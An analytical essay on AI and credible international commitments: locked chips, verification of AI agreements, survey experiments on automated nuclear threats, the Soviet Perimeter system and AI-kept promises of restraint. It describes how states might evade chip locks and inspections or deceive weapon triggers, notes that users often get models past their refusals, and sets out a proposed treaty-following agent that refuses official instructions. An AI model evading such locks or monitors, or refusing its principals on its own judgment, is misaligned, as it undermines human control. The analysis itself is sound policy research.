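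A recent American case suggests that governments may be unwilling to give rivals influence over their AI. The AI company Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a California court had found a parallel designation under another law unconstitutional, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling did not concern promises to other states, but a government that objects to an American supplier's influence over its AI is unlikely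 to give some of that influence to China or Russia. The case also shows that rivals may have to trust a machine's maker as well as its owner.

Locked chips have practical limits too. The owner of a weapon such as a drone might swap its locked chip for an ordinary one when a conflict begins, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult problem. A country that makes its own chips could also leave an agreement gradually by producing new ones without the lock. And blocking or disabling a chip can only prevent action, so it can support a promise of restraint but not a threat.

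A fixed time limit makes a lock more acceptable to its owner, and three months might be long enough for a crisis, but a lasting promise would need repeated renewals. If a state locks its chips for three months at a time and each renewal is 98 percent likely, the chance of 40 renewals in a row, enough for ten years, is only about 45 percent. Petrie and colleagues suggest that states renew their commitments well before they expire, so that the others get some warning if one intends to leave.

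### What other states can check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the verification of large-scale AI into four tasks. A state first declares which models it has trained and how it uses its AI chips. Other states then have to confirm that the declared models and their outputs were produced as claimed, that the models have the required properties, that the declared work accounts for all the computing in known data centres, and that the state has no hidden data centres.

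A state that cheats carefully would choose the violation inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false claims about declared models but only 20 percent of hidden data centres, a state that hides a data centre has an 80 percent chance of going undetected.

Looking for something hidden is the hardest task because a state has no simple way to show that a thing does not exist. Harack and colleagues give the example of a state that can open a known research team's work to inspection but would struggle to prove that no other team is doing forbidden work elsewhere. Machine-held threats and promises of restraint also depend on such negative claims: that there is no secret off switch for the threat, and no second system without the constraint.

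Inspectors can narrow the possibilities by counting chips, since a chip doing declared work is unavailable for anything else. If a country has a million AI chips and inspectors account for 98 percent of them, no more than 20,000 of those chips can be doing something secret. That is still a lot, because Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and running a finished model can take far fewer. A country might also have made chips that nobody counted.

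Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features inside the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure such things as power use;
- whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

States could begin to use the last three with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. States will probably be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Most of the six would also work poorly on a small system, which needs few staff and uses too little power to stand out. Only chip features and data taps might detect one. This gap is serious for machine-held commitments because the program that decides whether to retaliate might run on a single server in a bunker.

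The technology for checking a known model is further along. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other. Similar methods could let a rival test a model without learning how it works, while hiding the test questions from the model's owner, who might otherwise train it to pass.

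These methods can rely on confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that keeps data secret while the chip processes it. Harack thinks it is good enough for commercial models, but warns that its designers did not build it to withstand attacks by the United States or China. For state secrets, he suggests that a state's computers produce a digital fingerprint of their data as they work, without revealing the contents. The state later brings the data to a secure neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The fingerprint shows whether the data is genuine, and the centre's computers test whether it complies with the rules and report only the result.

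Most such checks establish what a state has already done, but a commitment is about what it will do, which makes locked chips especially relevant. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a device that would allow verifiable claims about a chip's future behaviour as well as its past. But the claims have to be technically precise. A chip can confirm how much computation went into a model far more easily than whether the model will respect another country's sovereignty. Petrie and colleagues expect that even the basic technology could take several years to develop.

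Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could do so after about five years of serious work. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expected verification to remain limited even then. The difficulty is partly political, because an inspector who learns where an automated threat system is and which sensors it relies on also learns how to disable it. The owner therefore has a good reason to keep inspectors away from the parts they most need to see.

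### Whether the machine needs the older tools

A government that says "We have switched it on" would like others to believe it whether or not it is true. Bagwell's work on imperfect observation suggests that a fake machine is just as useful as a real one once rivals are sure that it is real. The government therefore has to support its claim. If it swears an oath to its voters, it relies on audience costs. If it signs a treaty that lets inspectors in, it relies on whatever makes the state keep treaties. If it gives another country the only key, it has given a kind of hostage. Leskelä recognises the same problem when she writes that committing a delegate to its new incentives "must already be credible", and McCallum raised the same objection about central banks.

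If this regress never ends, the machine adds no credibility. Suppose the challenger believes that 5 percent of governments are resolute and that only a resolute government would really leave the machine on. The challenger then puts the chance of a fight at 5 percent, the same as without the machine, because the only governments that leave it on are those that would have fought anyway.

An advocate can reply that the claim needing support is now about a machine that already exists, which inspectors can examine before a crisis, rather than about a decision a leader has not yet made. The government also has less to gain by lying about the machine than by backing down in a crisis. In the version of the game with a few desperate challengers, 8 percent of all challengers attack whatever they believe. A defender with a real machine loses 100 when attacked, or 8 on average. A defender with a convincing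 fake gives way and loses 10, or 0.8 on average, so the fake saves it only 7.2.

If others are certain to discover a fake machine, a penalty just above 7.2 is therefore enough to deter the defender from installing one. If the chance of discovery is even, the penalty must exceed 14.4. Without the machine, the penalty must exceed 90 to make a leader fight once challenged. A state whose voters would impose a penalty of 20 could not make its threat believable by promising to fight, but it could by promising that its machine is real. The older tools still support the commitment, but a smaller penalty is enough when the state uses a machine.

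This advantage disappears if leaders can switch the machine off during the crisis, because the penalty would again have to exceed 90. The reply to the regress therefore works only if they cannot switch it off in time.

A threat can also deter a challenger that thinks each step will probably fail. Suppose the challenger sees a 45 percent chance that the machine is real, a 45 percent chance that nobody will stop it in time if it is real, and a 45 percent chance that it will work as described if nobody stops it. Multiplying the three gives a 9.1 percent chance of a fight, just above the threshold of 1 in 11. But the threshold rises with the prize. If the challenger stood to gain 50 instead of 10, it would hold back only if it saw more than a 1 in 3 chance of a fight, which would require about 70 percent confidence at each step.

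Partial belief helps a promise of restraint much less. Suppose a rival would lose 100 by starting a preventive war now and 1,000 if it waited and the other state then broke its promise. It will wait only if it thinks the chance of a breach is below 10 percent. If the promise depends entirely on a machine, the rival has to be about 97 percent confident of each of three things: that the constraint is real, that it will work, and that the state has no way around it, such as a second system hidden elsewhere.

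## Automated threats in experiments and in Cold War practice

No government has announced that a computer will make the final decision to fire its nuclear weapons, so researchers cannot observe how rivals respond to such a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, instead asked people to imagine one in three survey experiments in Britain, one of them with Members of Parliament (MPs). These experiments are probably the most direct evidence so far on whether automating a threat makes it more credible.

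### A Russian threat in 2030

Participants read about a hypothetical crisis in 2030. The war between Russia and Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, a fellow NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin publicly threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

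In one version, Putin would make the final decision himself, and British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that he had given the order to his military. In the other, Putin also announced that the response would be completely automated. Russian AI systems would launch a nuclear weapon if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and a computer would make the final decision. The agencies confirmed this order too, and confirmed that the Russians had switched the system on.

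Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line. They also rated how strongly they would support or oppose British forces joining in. The table compares responses to the automated threat and the human-held one.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
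| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Who makes the final decision | Stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (about 39 percent for both) |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | Down, but not by a statistically significant amount | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

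In Study 1, 20 percent of participants strongly opposed crossing the red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin would decide. But 42 to 47 percent still supported crossing it across the versions they read. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to make Russia seem more menacing and to raise support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. They found no significant effect on any of these, perhaps because either kind of nuclear threat had already alarmed people.

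Study 1 described a machine that nobody seemed able to overrule. Study 2 omitted the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real system might well have an override, and so left open whether the machine could be overruled. The automated threat was more credible than the human-held one in both studies, so members of the public evidently did not need to be assured that the machine was irrevocable. The effect on support for crossing the line was weaker in Study 2, perhaps because an override was possible, but the studies used different people at different times, and a significant result in only one of them is poor evidence that the effects differed.

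### What the comparison measures

Putin makes his threat in public in both versions, so he risks similar audience costs and damage to his reputation. The difference between the versions therefore approximates the effect of having a machine, rather than a human, carry out a public threat.

Before reading either version, all participants read a vaguer threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz found strong evidence that this threat was less credible and less effective than the two explicit ones. A leader can therefore make a threat more credible and effective by naming the trigger and the punishment, even without automating it.

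The automated version includes a second public announcement and more evidence of preparation, so some of the 12.3 points might come from showing readiness rather than from automation. A government could also show readiness by moving warheads to its missiles and leaving a person in charge of them.

A larger limitation is that the experiments assume successful verification. Participants learned from their own country's intelligence agencies that the system was on, which a real government might never know. If NATO saw an even chance that the system was real, and would treat a fake as an ordinary threat from Putin, the 12.3-point gain would shrink to about 6 points. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that a state would be very unlikely to share such a system's source code and might bluff to get the benefit without the danger.

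They suggest several reasons why rivals might believe the claim anyway. A government that is losing a war may seem desperate enough to automate its weapons, and an autocrat who distrusts his generals may seem more willing to rely on a computer. Spies or intercepted messages may provide evidence. A leader who publicly says that the system is on also puts his reputation at stake, so part of the threat's credibility comes from reputation, as it does with older kinds of threats.

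It is hard to tell whether Estonia was an easy or a difficult test. Britain has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty obligation to Estonia, and Russia has made nuclear threats over Ukraine that it did not carry out. These facts should make participants sceptical. But Russia has also accepted enormous losses in Ukraine, and it once built a partly automated launch system, so such a threat may sound more plausible from Russia than from most states.

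### The fear of a mistaken launch

The public's fear of accidents could cancel most of the machine's added credibility. A challenger compares the chance of a nuclear strike if it acts with the chance if it holds back. In the crisis game, if the chance of an unprovoked launch rises by 13 percentage points, the chance of a strike after a challenge has to rise by 11.8 points for the threat to deter as well as before. The 12.3-point increase in Study 1 would therefore strengthen deterrence by only half a point.

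Participants in Study 1 were nevertheless less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. They may not have made this comparison, or may have thought that backing down would end the crisis and lead Russia to switch the system off. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could itself encourage the target to back down. That makes sense if backing down shortens the danger. If the system would stay on for years anyway, the target gains much less safety by backing down.

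### Why MPs might back down without believing the threat more

Automation made the MPs less willing to cross the red line but did not make the threat more credible to them. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for this puzzling result but tested neither.

The first is uncertainty. MPs may have given the same best estimate for both threats but felt less sure of it for the automated one, because the technology was new and nobody can bargain with a computer. But greater uncertainty does not by itself justify more caution. Suppose an MP puts the chance of a strike at 39 percent if Putin decides, and thinks it equally likely to be 19 or 59 percent if a computer decides. The average chance is 39 percent in both cases, so the expected loss is the same. To be more cautious about the automated threat, the MP would have to dislike unknown odds for their own sake, as many people do.

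Schwartz and Horowitz compare this caution to Pascal's wager, the argument that avoiding an immense loss is wise even if the loss is unlikely. But the MPs thought nuclear use was equally likely in both versions, so by that argument they had the same reason to back down in both. Schwartz and Horowitz's point about bargaining is more promising. MPs may have thought that Putin could stop after one strike and negotiate, while a computer might continue firing. They were asked about the chance that Russia would use at least one weapon, so their answers would not have shown a difference in how much destruction they expected.

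The other explanation is that an automated threat gives politicians a better excuse for giving in. An MP who has to justify abandoning an ally to voters could say that nobody had ever faced such a machine before. This fits Levendusky and Horowitz's earlier finding that audience costs fall when a leader can point to new information. If this explanation is right, the machine makes the threat more effective by making it politically easier to give in, without making the threat more credible. The effect should also fade as automated threats become familiar, and another new and frightening weapon might work just as well.

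The sample was small, so nine points among 117 MPs is a net change of only ten or eleven people. Since each MP read both versions, some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing. But if they had given the expected answers, they would presumably also have rated the automated threat as more credible.

MPs are closer than the public to the people who would make the decision, so their answers on credibility deserve more weight. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude from this result that the incentives to automate launch systems are somewhat limited. In their later article, they call the 9-to-13-point changes "meaningful but modest".

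### Why leaders keep their hands free

A modest gain may not be worth the danger of an automatic war. In the crisis game, the defender benefits from binding itself only if the chance that it will be challenged anyway is below 1 in 10. More than 4 in 10 people in Study 1 supported crossing Putin's red line even when a computer would respond. A Russian leader who saw these figures could hardly be sure that the machine would never fire, although public support is not the same as the chance that NATO would act.

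Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, argues that leaders nearly always reach this conclusion and keep the flexibility to avoid a war they would regret. He expects the rare leaders who do tie their hands to tie them as loosely as they can. His argument is about commitments to go to war, and he accepts that governments may choose differently in other cases, such as when they write constitutions.

Some of Reiter's best evidence comes from alliance treaties. He finds that every alliance since 1945 has included flexible wording that allows a signatory to stay out of a war without violating the treaty. Once he takes that wording into account, he finds no clear violations. President Johnson believed in 1964 that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam, but Reiter treats this as an exception. Diplomats could have written stricter promises with almost no effort, so governments probably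 wanted the loopholes.

Reiter's evidence on brinkmanship is harder to interpret. Brinkmanship means deliberately creating a risk that a crisis will get out of control, in the hope that the other side will back down first. Reiter (2025) argues in *Brinkmanship* that governments carefully controlled this risk during the crises over Berlin, the Taiwan Strait and Cuba, and that wars have almost never started inadvertently since 1945. He also examined two data sets of coercion attempts involving nuclear-armed states and found no success he could attribute to brinkmanship, with the partial exception of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

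A peaceful record cannot rule out small risks, however. If leaders had accepted a 1 percent chance of accidental war in each of 50 crises, the chance of avoiding accidental war in all of them would still have been about 60 percent. A 1 percent chance of nuclear war might be enough to frighten an opponent. Reiter's case therefore depends more on archival evidence of leaders' intentions than on the absence of accidental wars.

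The absence of automatic commitments to go to war does not by itself show why leaders avoid them. Leaders may fear losing control, as Reiter argues, but they may also doubt that anyone would believe such a commitment. For most of the period since 1945, few states could have built a system to carry one out automatically. Better technology would weaken only this last obstacle.

Reiter expects leaders to prefer sunk costs to tying their hands, since sunk costs strengthen a commitment without making war harder to avoid. However, Altman and Quek found almost no clear cases of states burning money to show resolve. If both are right, governments mostly avoid pure versions of either signal and choose measures that would be useful anyway, such as stronger forces.

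Schwartz and Horowitz agree that most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use. They think a government would be most tempted if it feared a strike on its leadership, expected a rapid conventional defeat or was already losing a war. A desperate leader may care less about avoiding an unintended war because the existing one is already going badly.

### Perimeter, the Soviet Dead Hand

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an American attack had killed its leaders. In *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, Reiter (2025) argues that even this system, seemingly the obvious counterexample to Reiter's position, did not give a computer the power to start a war.

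Several descriptions support him. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had activated Perimeter, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked for a communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) describes three officers in Dead Hand's bunker who would launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and trigger the launch of the remaining missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man with a launch button. In both accounts, the system determined when people in the bunker could launch, but they still had to decide whether to do it. RAND calls Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands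 from national leaders, which could be true even if an officer had to press the button.

Some former Soviet officials described a more automatic system. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), an American defence contractor's study, includes an interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces who had been responsible for their control systems. In December 1992 he said that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would launch the command rockets, and that there was "no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set the system off, he replied that it was not on and was to be activated only in a crisis.

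*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that another general, Andrian Danilevich, contradicted Korobushin, saying the Soviets had explored automatic systems but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several other interviewees agreed with Korobushin that the automatic trigger was in place for use in a crisis.

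Korobushin's job makes his testimony hard to dismiss, although the record of it comes from notes rather than a recording. The Soviets may have built an automatic trigger and also kept officers in the system, or the officials may have been describing different designs. Reiter's reading seems plausible, but his conclusion is firmer than these interviews justify.

Even the fully automatic version would be a poor example of a state tying its hands in a dispute. Leaders had to switch it on, and it would respond only to signs of a nuclear attack, so it could not have forced Moscow to fight over Berlin or Cuba. Its main purpose was to overcome doubt about whether anyone would survive to order retaliation. For a threat such as Putin's in the experiment, the harder problem is whether a living leader would choose to carry it out.

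### A secret machine

The Soviets also kept Perimeter secret, as they do with the doomsday machine in the film Dr. Strangelove. A machine that rivals do not know about deters no additional challenges, but its owner still bears the risk of a malfunction.

According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, when the journalist Nicholas Thompson told James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, about Perimeter, Woolsey said, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Experts had by then been publishing articles about the system since the early 1990s. The Independent reported that when the American analyst Bruce Blair first made his claims about it, other specialists thought the claims were probably wrong but could not rule them out. Publicity from a respected expert was evidently not enough to make the system fully believable.

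The secrecy makes more sense if Perimeter was meant to influence Soviet leaders as well as deter the Americans. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a report by Thompson in *Wired*, in which two men familiar with the system said its purpose was to restrain their own side. Leaders who feared that an American strike would destroy their ability to retaliate might launch too soon after a warning. If they knew retaliation was certain, they could wait to find out whether the attack was real. This would work just as well if the Americans knew nothing about Perimeter.

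### The case for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who had both worked on nuclear weapons in government or the military, proposed a more automated system for the United States. Their article, *America Needs a Dead Hand*, also appears on the website of Air University, a US Air Force institution. They argued that new weapons left a president too little time to respond. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and a submarine-launched one about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive undetected.

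Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would detect the attack, choose the matching response and order it. Field points out that this system, unlike Perimeter, would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion. It would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, so a false warning could start a war.

Lowther and McGiffin considered other ways to deal with the shortage of time. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, attack first if it had evidence that an enemy was about to strike, or place weapons near its rivals to push them into arms control talks. They admitted that AI had many failures and that every option carried serious risks. They wrote that their main concern was to draw attention to the shrinking time for decisions, whichever solution the country chose.

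O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that they had exaggerated the danger. Hypersonic glide vehicles are harder to track than ordinary intercontinental missiles, but they are slower over long distances, which gives a president more time. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are difficult to detect, but that has been true for decades. A nuclear-powered torpedo might destroy a port, but it could not reach a command post in Nebraska.

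O'Brien also doubted that a computer could understand a crisis from unreliable information. An enemy would try to deceive American sensors before a war and would attack sensors and communications once it began. The program that had beaten the best human Go players, by contrast, had complete information about the board. AI has improved greatly since 2019, and O'Brien's doubts about its handling of ambiguous data are less persuasive now. But a better model still cannot recover information from a sensor that the enemy has destroyed, and it may have no way to tell that a convincing signal is false.

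Horowitz made a related objection in an interview with Field. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so developers would have to train an early-warning system entirely on simulated data. He also thought the United States had little need to react so quickly, because it could always retaliate with weapons that survived a first strike.

Lowther and McGiffin object that a country that waits to retaliate must accept that many of its people will already be dead. But an automatic launch would not stop the missiles already on their way. It might destroy weapons the enemy had not yet fired, or use American missiles before they were destroyed, but otherwise it would save lives only if it deterred the attack. An attacker that expects retaliation from submarines already has a very strong reason not to strike, so automating the launch would probably add little deterrence.

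O'Brien recommends less drastic ways to protect the chain of command: mobile command posts, backup communications, an Air Force One that can refuel in flight, and letters of last resort for submarine commanders, like those British prime ministers write. These measures would make retaliation more certain while leaving a person to decide whether an attack had happened.

### Promises to keep a human in control

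Schwartz and Horowitz list the United States, China, Britain and France among the nuclear powers that have made some public commitment to human control of nuclear launches, and note that Russia has not. President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast noted that, as far as was known, President Trump had not withdrawn from this understanding. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the American defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop.

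In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz still described that understanding as informal. They proposed a binding treaty that would include more nuclear-armed states and require them to write the ban into their own laws. They expect compliance to be extremely difficult or even impossible to verify, so the treaty, like other promises, would rely on the political and legal consequences of breaking it.

The promises are also vaguely worded. The Arms Control Association, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, sees a growing consensus that machines must not replace human judgement in a launch, but no agreed definitions or means of holding governments to account. A human would count as being in the loop both in Perimeter, if an officer in the bunker had to press the button, and in a system that gave an officer one minute to approve a computer's recommendation.

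The promises also do not rule out AI in the steps that lead to a decision. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who said in October 2024 that advanced AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". A president could keep the sole authority to launch while relying on AI for nearly all information about an attack.

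The promises are vague, but they make it harder to threaten automated retaliation openly, because a government that has promised human control would have to break its word in public. It could avoid the embarrassment by keeping the machine secret, but then the machine would not deter anyone. Russia has made no such promise, so it could announce an automated threat without breaking its word.

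## Promises of restraint kept by AI systems

The Soviet Perimeter system and the proposed American Dead Hand both concern threats, but an AI system might also keep a promise not to attack. Patell and Guest study a promise that other states would have good reason to doubt, because it comes from a country that may soon be too strong for anyone to punish.

Some writers expect that the first country with AI that outperforms people at most mental work could defeat even nuclear-armed rivals and dominate them indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that any country could do this. But fear alone might lead a rival to start a war to prevent such domination. The United States has some chance of building such AI well before other countries, so it would benefit from a believable promise not to threaten their survival.

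The older tools are weakest here. Foreign governments punish a broken promise by withholding later cooperation, which a dominant state might no longer need. Domestic law may not help much either. A 2014 bill, which Congress never passed, would have given Congress more say over any "significant armed conflict", meaning a combat operation that lasts more than a week or that the president expects to last that long. A first strike with AI-designed weapons might take less than a week, so the bill might not have covered it.

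### What the promise has to cost

In Patell and Guest's model, the stronger state knows whether it is aggressive or restrained, but its rival does not. The stronger state first sends a signal, for example by accepting a penalty for breaking its promise. The rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits. If it waits, the stronger state gains an overwhelming advantage and decides whether to exploit it. The table adds invented payoffs.

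| Outcome | Restrained state | Aggressive state | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks first | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| The rival waits, and the state holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The rival waits, and the state exploits its advantage | 0 | +500 | −1,000 |

The rival faces the same losses as in the earlier example of a preventive war, so it again waits only if it thinks the chance of a broken promise is 10 percent or less.

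If an aggressive state would gain 500 by exploiting the advantage, a penalty of 400 would still leave it with a gain of 100, so it would break its promise. The penalty has to be at least as large as the gain, here 500, and both kinds of state can then accept it and keep the promise.

A sunk cost cannot give the rival the same assurance. Suppose the rival will wait only if the stronger state first burns some of its wealth. A restrained state would burn up to 100, because it would lose that much in a war. An aggressive state would burn up to 600, because it would avoid the war and also gain 500 later. The rival would therefore have to demand more than 600 to deter the aggressive state, which is far more than the restrained state would burn.

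In one special case, a penalty can reveal that a state is aggressive. An aggressive state may fear that if it doesn't use its advantage, the rival will catch up and become dangerous. Suppose that would leave it 150 worse off. If the penalty is 650, using the advantage would also leave it 150 worse off, so it would rather fight now and lose 100. It therefore refuses the penalty, while a restrained state accepts it. The rival learns which kind of state it faces, but an aggressive state's refusal leads to the war that the promise was meant to prevent.

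### Shifting power and shifting intentions

Even a penalty large enough today may fail later. One reason is that it has to restrain a future state much stronger than the present one, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. If progress in AI raises the gain from dominance from 500 to 1,000, a penalty of 500 no longer works, and by then nobody may be able to impose a larger one. The state's past good conduct is also weak evidence of how it will behave, because other countries could still resist it at the time.

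The type-shift problem is that the state's intentions may change after the rival has decided to wait. Voters may elect a new government, or the same leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. In the model, the chance of such a change is subject to the same 10 percent limit, the cost of war divided by the loss from domination. If a restrained state had a 2 percent chance of turning aggressive each year, the cumulative chance would pass 10 percent in the sixth year.

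A penalty of 500 would restrain a government with the preferences of the aggressive state in the table, whenever it came to power. A change of government is therefore dangerous only if the new leaders value dominance at more than the penalty, and nobody can know in advance how much future leaders will value it.

A rival that is uncertain about the technology needs less confidence in the promise. Suppose the rival is sure that the state would exploit an overwhelming advantage, but sees only a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and a 50 percent chance that this state would reach it first. The chance of domination is then 25 percent, which is still enough to justify an attack. A promise kept by an AI system would reduce it to 10 percent if the rival thought the promise 60 percent likely to hold. In the earlier example of a preventive war, the rival had to be about 97 percent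 confident of each of three conditions, namely that the constraint was real, that it would work and that the state had no way around it. Here, about 84 percent confidence in each would be enough. The promise may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

### AI that cannot or will not help

A foreclosure guarantee would deal with both problems by removing the third row of the table. If the state cannot exploit its advantage, it no longer matters how much it would gain by doing so or who is in power.

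One kind of guarantee limits what AI systems can do. A country might build only systems that lack the skills to design decisive new weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. But these skills may appear on their own as AI becomes more capable in general, so developers would have to find and remove them. The other kind leaves the skills in place and makes the system refuse to use them, even when its operator asks. Developers cannot yet make refusals reliable, and users have often gotten models to do what developers tried to prevent.

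Either guarantee also needs verification and has to carry over to later systems, and both requirements raise the difficulties described earlier. Scope is another problem, because general scientific research can lead to weapons. A limit broad enough to close that route might stop AI from helping with much useful science. A state that accepted such a limit would bear that loss every year, whether or not it ever wanted to break its promise.

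An easier step would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications such as OpenAI's. The United States has already pledged this in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Patell and Guest think the change would send a signal even if officials could easily get around it, and that a public process for amending the specification could strengthen the signal. But much of the credibility would then come from the outcry over an amendment, which is an audience cost.

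### Weapons that fire only in defence

Active shields are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed them in 1986, observing that defence had traditionally needed weapons that were also useful for attack. A weapon that could recognise an attack and would fire only in response to one could not start a war.

Rivals would first have to be confident that the weapon has this limit, and that its owner cannot remove it and is not building replacements without it. Existing locks on nuclear weapons are only a partial precedent. Kennedy's locks on American weapons in Europe restrained the people with physical access to them, whereas an active shield would have to stop the government that holds the codes.

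Active shields would also have to make up a large enough share of the arsenal. If a state has 1,000 missiles and needs 300 for a successful first strike, locking 700 still leaves it enough to strike. It would have to lock at least 701, and more if a strike with fewer missiles might succeed.

The third condition is that neither side can deceive the weapon. Its owner might stage an attack on itself to unlock it. On 31 August 1939 German agents faked a Polish raid on a radio station at Gleiwitz to help justify the invasion of Poland, and a government with locked weapons would have a further reason to try something similar. A rival would want to hide a real attack so that the weapons stayed locked. When the two sides negotiate what counts as an attack, each has an incentive to argue for a test it secretly knows how to fool.

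Systems with simpler limits are harder to fool. Patell and Guest suggest missiles that disable themselves when they enter a rival's airspace, because a missile can determine its location more easily than it can determine who started a war. But such a missile could not retaliate against that rival either, so for deterrence its owner would need other weapons that the rival did not fear as a first-strike force.

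A partial guarantee may be enough. If the locks make a first strike likely to fail but leave defence likely to succeed, a rival has less reason to attack preemptively, even if it doubts that every lock will work.

### Automatic loss of assets

Automatic degradation leaves the state able to attack but makes it lose valuable assets of its own if it does. When the mechanism detects a first strike by the state, it locks or destroys assets such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. Patell and Guest give the simple example of a switch that cuts power to important military data centres.

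This is a penalty, so it has to meet the condition in the model. If the assets are worth 600 and the mechanism would detect 90 percent of first strikes, the expected penalty is 540, enough to offset a gain of 500. If it would detect only 80 percent, the expected penalty is 480, which is less than the gain, and the promise fails. The negotiators also have to decide how long the assets stay locked. A state that could win in a day might not mind losing its data centres for a month, unless it needed them to continue the attack.

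To disarm a state under automatic degradation, a rival has to fabricate evidence of an attack, whereas with active shields it has to hide a real one, perhaps by jamming sensors. Patell and Guest suggest that fabricating evidence may be harder than hiding an attack if the evidence consists of authenticated messages, but may be easier if the mechanism relies on radar or seismic sensors. A state would be reluctant to put its most valuable assets at risk without strong protection against a false trigger.

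An override would help after a false alarm, but it might also let a dominant state escape the penalty. The Iran snapback had such an override, since the Security Council could vote to continue sanctions relief. The state could also build new systems outside the mechanism. Patell and Guest suggest that detecting such a project could trigger the penalty, but the mechanism would then have to recognise forbidden research as well as an attack.

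All these devices could expose the state that adopts them to more demands, because rivals can press for more promises about its AI once it can make them reliably. A time lock protects Schelling's bank clerk, but a state that can install new locks at any time may come under pressure to do so. Patell and Guest therefore recommend looking for mechanisms that are useful for meeting reasonable demands, such as respecting sovereignty, but of little use for meeting others.

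### Treaty-following AI

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose a device that could support a wider range of agreements. It adapts law-following AI, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others for AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law. A treaty-following agent carries out its government's instructions unless the goal, or a step towards it, would breach a particular treaty.

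Suppose a treaty bans cyberattacks on power grids, and an official tells an agent to disable the computers of a foreign port. The agent looks for provisions that might apply and finds that the port shares equipment with the local grid. It considers the plausible meanings of "power grid", consults earlier rulings if the text is unclear, and estimates how likely the operation is to breach the treaty. If the risk is higher than the treaty permits, the agent refuses and may suggest another plan.

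The agent's choice depends on whether an action is lawful, not on whether the gain would outweigh the punishment. The limit would therefore not weaken as the gain from a breach grew, which could make it useful against the power-shift problem. However, it restricts only what the state does through its agents. The state could still break the treaty with human officials or with an agent outside the agreement, such as another ministry's agent if the treaty bound only the defence ministry's.

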